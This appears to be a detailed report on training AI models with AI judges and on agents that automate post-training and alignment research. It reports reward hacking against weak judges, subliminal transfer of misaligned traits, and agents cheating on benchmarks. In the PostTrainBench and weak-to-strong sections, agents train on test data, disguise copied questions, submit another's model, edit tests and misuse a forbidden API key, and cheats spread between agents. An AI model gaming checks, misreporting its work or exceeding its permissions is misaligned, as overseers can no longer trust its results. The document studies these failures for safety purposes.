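| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Experts therefore don't necessarily have to write the rubrics, but their knowledge still helps when the reference answers include it. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have done well in both. A smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions, which have known answers, suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

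A later study from the same company, Scale AI, tested this concern directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

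| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new credit was wrong by the panel's standard. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, often accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or that discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

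A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one such case from Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning. The trained model's answers became more complete, but less concise and less accurate. The model could earn safety points by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

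### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model as its own judge. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them. The researchers paired the highest-graded and lowest-graded answers, then trained the model on these pairs to make it more likely to give the better one. The new model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

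After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and judging. It beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that also relies on an AI judge. People supplied some initial examples and the grading instructions, but did not label the new answers. The method is appealing because the judge can improve along with the model. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing versions did poorly at mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead.

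A judge that changes with the model can also get worse. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained code models on 5,000 of their own programs, chosen with different filters. When the filter was the model passing or failing its own programs, its acceptance scores rose while its coding benchmark results fell.

A filter changes the training data only by accepting some programs more often than others, so it has almost no effect once the model accepts nearly everything it writes. Checks on whether a program compiled and met fixed quality rules held up better, because they stayed the same as the model changed. Even so, every version ended up worse than its starting point. Song and colleagues mainly used a model with 1.1 billion weights, so stronger models may do better. Also, a program that compiles can still give the wrong result.

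One compromise is to freeze the judge. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, uses a frozen copy of the starting model to grade answers against a rubric and a reference answer. This prevents the judge from drifting, but the model in training can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a set of prompts, a filter removes bad answers, and the student trains on the rest. One weakness is that the student trains mostly on situations that the teacher's choices lead to. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would have avoided, it has had little training in how to recover.

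In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answer. At each point in the text, a frozen teacher model calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next fragment, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every fragment instead of one score for the whole answer. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses this method to train AI judges.

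The teacher can also see information that the student can't. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the teacher had a rubric that the student, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, did not have. Training the student on its own answers raised its HealthBench score from 0.169 to 0.215, but training it on the teacher's answers lowered the score to 0.154. Because imitation eventually stops helping, *OPD Before RL* (2026) follows it with reinforcement learning on the same rubrics.

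In distillation, people choose the teacher model, the prompts and any filters or rubrics. Nobody has to judge individual answers, so the choice of teacher may be the most important human decision.

### When a higher score means a worse model

Over-optimization occurs when optimizing answers further for a judge's score lowers their true quality. The simplest way to optimize for the score is to have a model write *n* answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Developers can use that answer as it is or train the model on it.

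To measure how quality changes as *n* grows, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, would have needed far too many human labels. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected answers by a small model's score and used the large model to measure their "true" quality. It rose at first and then fell, following this law:

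true quality = d(α − βd)

Quality here means the gain over the starting model. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that improvement. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the system's answers have changed.

To calculate the KL divergence, take an answer from the new system and work out how many times likelier the new system is to give it than the starting model was. Then take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the result over the new system's answers. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is 0. If the new system is twice as likely to give each of its answers, it is log 2, or about 0.69. For picking the best of *n* answers, the formula is:

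KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers per prompt | KL | d | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

Quality peaks at d = α / 2β = 2. Generating 22,000 answers per prompt would give no better quality than generating six, even though the winning answers would score much higher. Sixteen answers already give 90% of the maximum gain.

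Random noise in the judge's scores would not normally cause this decline. If the noise follows a bell curve, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score itself. A decline means something else is wrong. For example, the judge may overrate certain features, and the search then finds answers in which those features are extreme.

Gao and colleagues proposed the law using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. They found a similar law for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), but training required a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that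 this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality from overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. With a model of 70 billion weights in place of people, they trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality that each could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. This fits their theory, in which the best possible gain is proportional to:

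√min(KL, log M)

Squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, thus raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The theory also implies that the safe KL grows with log M, so a team with ten times as much data can safely pick from roughly ten times as many answers. The simplified formula leaves out how relevant the comparisons are to each prompt, so a team can't use it to calculate its exact limit. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the theory with human preferences, and they reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training the model. The gradual decline under GPT-4o-mini in Mahmoud and colleagues' study is better evidence that over-optimization also occurs when a model is trained with an AI judge.

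### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that don't appear in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After removing any output in the wrong format, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. The fresh copy then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

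More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes models misbehave in other ways, and had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

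In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of this material, removing wrong answers and anything an AI judge found suspicious. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of these recommended murder. Training data can therefore pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A team that distils from a model that tends to cheat may pass on that tendency even if it keeps only the honest-looking solutions.

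The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or a very similar base model. This is evidence that the data didn't contain hidden references to the trait, because other models should also have been able to learn from those. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start with identical weights, one small step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, and almost always moves it closer. Roughly speaking, the same small changes to the weights that produce the teacher's numbers also produce its other behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover the size of the effect after a full training run.

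Researchers still dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in open-weight models, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. It appeared with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains a small add-on to the model, and was strongest for add-ons of medium size. It also depended on the system prompt. One model chose the wolf 98% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but only 1% of the time with a different one.

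These findings make it less likely that hidden traits spread in every training run, but they don't rule it out for the larger GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The dependence on the system prompt also means that an audit with the wrong prompt could miss the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced subliminal learning to a single pattern in the teacher's internal activity. When researchers removed this pattern while the teacher was generating data, almost none of the teacher's trait reached the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for one trait can miss the change. Traits can also persist over several generations of models, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that they slowly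 weaken.

### Loss of variety over generations

Model collapse is the gradual loss of information when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 software bugs involves a leap year, and a model writes 1,000 practice bugs, each with that same chance of involving one. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them does. If so, a successor trained only on those bugs may never produce a leap-year bug.

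*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with a small language model and Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model trained on text the previous one wrote. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the original model would never have made. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

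Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that earlier experiments on model collapse were unrealistic because each new dataset replaced the old one. In practice, developers keep their old data and add to it. The team trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Performance on new stories got worse from one generation to the next when synthetic data replaced the original stories, but stayed the same or improved when synthetic data was added to them. A larger set of purely synthetic stories did not prevent the decline, so the benefit came from keeping the originals and not just from having more data.

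They also proved the result for a simple linear model. If data accumulates, the *i*th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, and its random errors add an amount proportional to 1/i² to the model's error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the full amount, and the error grows without limit.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share is not enough.

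The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for errors that keep growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on real data alone. A model could be stable for many generations and still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Position* (2025), a paper about this dispute, points out that accumulation can keep errors bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Companies often have to choose between synthetic data and no additional data, so synthetic data can be worth using even if real data would be better.

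The risk of model collapse also applies to an overnight loop that does no pretraining. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), repeatedly fine-tuning a model on generated data creates the same kind of loop, even when the original model learned from real text.

### What a supervisor should ask for

The person approving a training run needs evidence from outside the process that produced the rewards and data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. A fixed difference in strictness keeps the gap between their scores constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without a matching improvement in its answers.

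When a stronger judge is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It could therefore help a team decide when to stop training, but it can't show that the rubric itself is bad.

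A supervisor can ask for the following before approving the new model:

| Evidence | Reason to investigate |
| --- | --- |
| A record of which model wrote, filtered or graded each part of the data, and that model's own audit results | The teacher failed an audit, or shares a base model with the student and has no audit |
| The principles or rubrics, and the source of any reference answers | Nearly all the criteria reward adding something, and few penalise errors or padding |
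| Scores over time from the training judge and an independent judge | The gap between them grows |
| Human comparisons with the starting model, without the rubric and without knowing which is which | People prefer the starting model |
| Human labels from several points in training, or for several values of *n* | Quality peaked earlier, but the team chose the version with the highest training score |
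| A broad audit of the student, using the training system prompt as well as others | The student shows behaviour that is absent from its training data |
| The amount of original human data in each round, and results on rare kinds of task | Rare tasks get worse while the average improves |

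## Letting AI agents run the training experiments

A supervisor can also hand the whole training process to an agent. The agent plans a change, builds the data, trains the model, tests it, keeps or discards the result, then starts again. People choose the goal and the budget, and may look closely only at the final model.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed record of one such run. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one processor to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that had only been pretrained, to write short Python functions. The target benchmark was HumanEval, a standard set of such exercises.

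1. **Plan.** The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock and tried the untrained model on 20 exercises. It solved none.
2. **Build data.** It searched the web for coding exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that contained one of more than 70 function names from the test.
3. **Train.** The first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again.
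4. **Test.** A missing configuration file crashed the test program. The agent found the file, and the model then solved 28.7% of 150 exercises.
5. **Keep or discard.** With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more on 30,000 examples. The new version scored 37.3%, so the agent submitted it.

The run took 104 steps and cost $4.62 in model fees. The agent lost more than half its time to a mistake that a quick estimate of the running time would have prevented, but it recovered without help.

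### PostTrainBench

Post-training is the training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. PostTrainBench measures how well agents can do it alone. It pairs four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks. For each task, the agent gets internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, but no starter code, data or settings. It may not train on the test questions, change the test program or submit a different model. An AI judge reads the agent's code afterwards, and a run that breaks the rules receives the base model's score.

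Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original study, from March 2026. The table compares the models it trained with the untrained base models and with the versions their developers released, averaged over all four base models.

| Test | Untrained | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
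| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Python exercises (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training raised scores less. Function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program, therefore counts for only about 7% of the total, but it accounted for about a third of Opus 4.6's gain.

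Much of that gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models scored 8.5% on the science questions, where random guessing would give 25%. When the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats, and think that approaching 50% will probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. The agents rarely tried these. All relied mainly on training the models to imitate examples, and only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, as a second stage.

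Agents beat the official version in three cases:

| Model and test | Agent | Official version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B, graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

The official versions took thousands of processor hours, but they also have to hold a conversation, write code and refuse dangerous requests. An agent that trains for one test can sacrifice every other ability. These wins are good evidence that agents can optimize a narrow, measurable skill using few processor hours, but they provide little evidence about whether agents could produce a general assistant.

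### How the agents cheated

The AI judge found 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data, across five agents. The crudest method was to load the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 science questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit to the test. Other agents copied test questions into scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once did this and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target those failures.

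Some contamination may have been accidental. The public copy of the function-calling test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it with three of the four base models. Runs that the judge catches don't count, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes, so the same agent's winning 89% result deserves some caution.

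Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work after several failed attempts to train the model. It admitted this in a code comment. In early trials, an agent had also edited the test program to raise its score.

The agents had access to an OpenAI API key because the test program needed one for its AI judge. Their instructions banned any other use. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban two and a half hours into a run. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the model could no longer see the instruction by then. A team can prevent this by keeping the key on the separate machine that does the scoring.

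Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most contamination flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving agents better tools and more practice

Agents waste much of their time on errors that human engineers have learned to avoid. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a set of tools and rules based on some of what those engineers have learned. Before each round, the agent must state the main problem it has observed, the change it will make and what would count as success. The data must then pass a check before it is used. If it fails, the agent has to repair it or look for a different source. All training goes through one standard program. After testing, the agent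 reads 15 random answers, decides whether each main kind of failure comes from the data, the training or the way the test presents its questions, and adds an entry to a permanent log.

On PostTrainBench, this raised GPT-5.4 from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, from 12.1% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues also removed one part at a time while GPT-5.4 trained Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Score |
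| --- | --- |
| All tools | 32.6% |
| Without the data tools | 29.1% |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1% |
| Without the test tools | 24.0% |
| Without the training tools | 20.2% |
| No special tools | 26.7% |

Three of the partial toolsets did worse than no tools, perhaps because the remaining rules assumed the missing part. Chance may also have contributed, since repeated runs of one agent in the original study often differed by a few points. Removing the log had the largest effect on how much work the agent did. With all the tools, the agent tested 111 trained versions and kept seven improvements. Without logging and planning, it tested 30 and kept two, because it lost track of which version it was testing and which fixes had worked.

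RSI-Dojo trains the agent itself to be better at post-training. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, turned published research datasets into 281 practice tasks and had stronger models attempt them. They discarded attempts that cheated, showed bad working habits or failed to improve the target model, then fine-tuned two smaller models on the remaining 324. The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%. It completed a valid training run on all 28 tasks, up from 15 before fine-tuning.

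On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53% after training on sessions that passed both filters, compared with 31% when the researchers filtered only for good habits and 26% when they filtered only for results. An agent can apparently learn bad habits from a session that happened to end well.

Gao, Yu and colleagues also collected recent scores:

| Agent | PostTrainBench score | Source of the score |
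| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | Official results |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | Official results |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0% | RSI-Dojo team, with AutoTrainess tools |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | Official results |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | Official results |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | RSI-Dojo team, with AutoTrainess tools |
| Official versions of the trained models | 51.1% | Reference |

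The two sets of results are not fully comparable. The RSI-Dojo team used a weaker processor but downloaded useful datasets for the agents in advance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also distilled from a larger model in ten of its 28 runs, which the rules allow. Even so, the best scores now exceed what Rank and colleagues thought format fixes alone could achieve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%.

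The RSI-Dojo model trains smaller models, but its developers have not yet used it to train its own successor.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People may one day have to supervise models much more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the strong model ends up more accurate than the weak one, even though many of the labels are wrong. This can happen because the strong model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels only have to elicit it.

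The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% from the teacher's labels has a PGR of (65 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.25. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

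In Anthropic's April 2026 project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without the correct labels, and could send predictions to a remote server that returned the PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code.

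Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they had far more working hours and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. But $22 an hour is cheap for research, and a laboratory could run many more agents at once.

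Specialists would recognise most of the agents' methods. One method was to look inside the strong model for a pattern that separated true statements from false ones, then trust the teacher's labels more where they agreed with that pattern. Understanding and checking the solutions took Wen and colleagues far less time than inventing them would have.

The starting instructions made a large difference. When each agent got a different, deliberately vague direction, the team explored widely. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they finished at almost three times the human score, well below 0.97. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from running a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment.

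That finding seems to conflict with AutoTrainess, where rules helped, possibly because AutoTrainess standardises engineering, such as how to start a training run and where to save the results. The agents in the safety experiment already had working training code, so a fixed sequence mainly limited what they could try. Wen and colleagues also based their observation on development trials and did not confirm it at full scale.

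The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five test examples they were least sure about.
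- One approach was to train the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training), keep the model with the best test score and use it to train the next generation.

The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these methods. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Limiting how often agents could request a score helped only when the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours. At any more practical limit, the agents budgeted their requests and still cheated.

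### Why the best of 100 candidates looks better than it is

The best of many seeds scores well partly by luck, like the best of 100 useless changes on the 200 held-out bugs. A team can estimate how large this effect is. Suppose an agent produces 100 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. It scores each version on 500 questions. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from the true value by chance, is:

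√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

Most versions will therefore score between 66% and 74%. On average, the highest of 100 independent scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 75%, a false gain of five points.

The size of this false gain depends on the number of candidates and the number of questions:

| Candidates | False gain with 500 questions | False gain with 5,000 questions |
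| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |

A loop that tries five changes a night reaches 100 candidates in 20 nights. The false gain is usually smaller than in the table, because all the versions answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. If the versions share half the random variance, the false gain for 100 candidates and 500 questions falls from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

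The team can remove the false gain by scoring the winner once on a fresh held-out set of 500 questions that played no part in choosing it. Its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 70%, the same as for any other version. But if the team scores ten finalists on the fresh set and adopts the one with the highest score, luck will again inflate that score by about three points.

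The new score still has a standard error of two points, which is too large to confirm a small gain. If two models answer separate sets of questions, each must answer about 4,200 for a true two-point difference to be twice the standard error of the difference. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

In PostTrainBench, a model trained by an agent scored 33% on graduate-level science, and the official model scored 31%. The difference could easily be luck, because with 448 questions each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and Rank and colleagues picked this case out of hundreds of runs.

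In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents could score their methods as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their results on the test set. PGR also magnifies chance differences in accuracy. If the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart, a chance gain of five points in accuracy adds 0.25 to the PGR. A gain of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could explain why one of the agents' methods scored 0.97 and another 0.93.

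### Whether the gains transferred

Wen and colleagues tested two of the best methods on tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. They allowed some adjustment of the settings but no changes to the methods.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best | Not given | 0.75 | Worse than the teacher alone |

The best method still performed well in mathematics but lost half its advantage in coding, where it did about twice as well as the human baseline. The second method relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

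The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had scored 0.78. The trial was small, and a better method or a better way of reading the model's preferences might have worked. Still, the agents had found tricks that suited two models and one dataset, and people discovered this only by testing the method elsewhere.

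A second project, from August 2026, gave agents a broader task. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents train models to reduce ten faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and public benchmarks measured each one. The agents could not copy Claude's own behaviour into the model, and another agent read every proposed method before it ran.

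Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic therefore sees the results as a reason to let agents find promising methods and have people refine them.

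These gains transferred better than the earlier ones. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, in Petri audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With just over 2,000 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

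That result is impressive, but the agents were trying to reduce faults that people already knew how to measure, and a rare or new fault has no benchmark. The researchers rejected methods that damaged abilities on a fixed list, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed. They also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the attempts because Opus 4.8 usually reveals them in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

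### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share a forum can spread cheats as well as good ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and an agent could pass only by using a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

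When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. The reason was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When that sentence was added to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

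Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These results come mainly from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

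Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the difference the label made. The record also contains working code that passes a test nobody can pass honestly, and agents can still see that code when it is labeled as rejected.

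A team can therefore do better by removing rejected cheats from the shared record and keeping them in a log that only people and monitors can read. Starting each problem with a fresh agent also helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

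Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 30% after three rounds, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates in ordinary work may be very different.

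In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents discovered the first cheat themselves. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. They set up a simulated mathematics conference in which 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents shared a library of results and were told not to cheat.

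One agent found that a flaw in the lightweight program checking the submissions let it get credit for proofs that proved nothing. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the trick spread through the library and used up all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the false proofs, refused to continue or filed complaints. Another 62 of the 100 never learned of the trick. This was a single run, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen again. But it shows that a formal proof system, normally among the strongest verifiers, can fail because of the simpler program around it.

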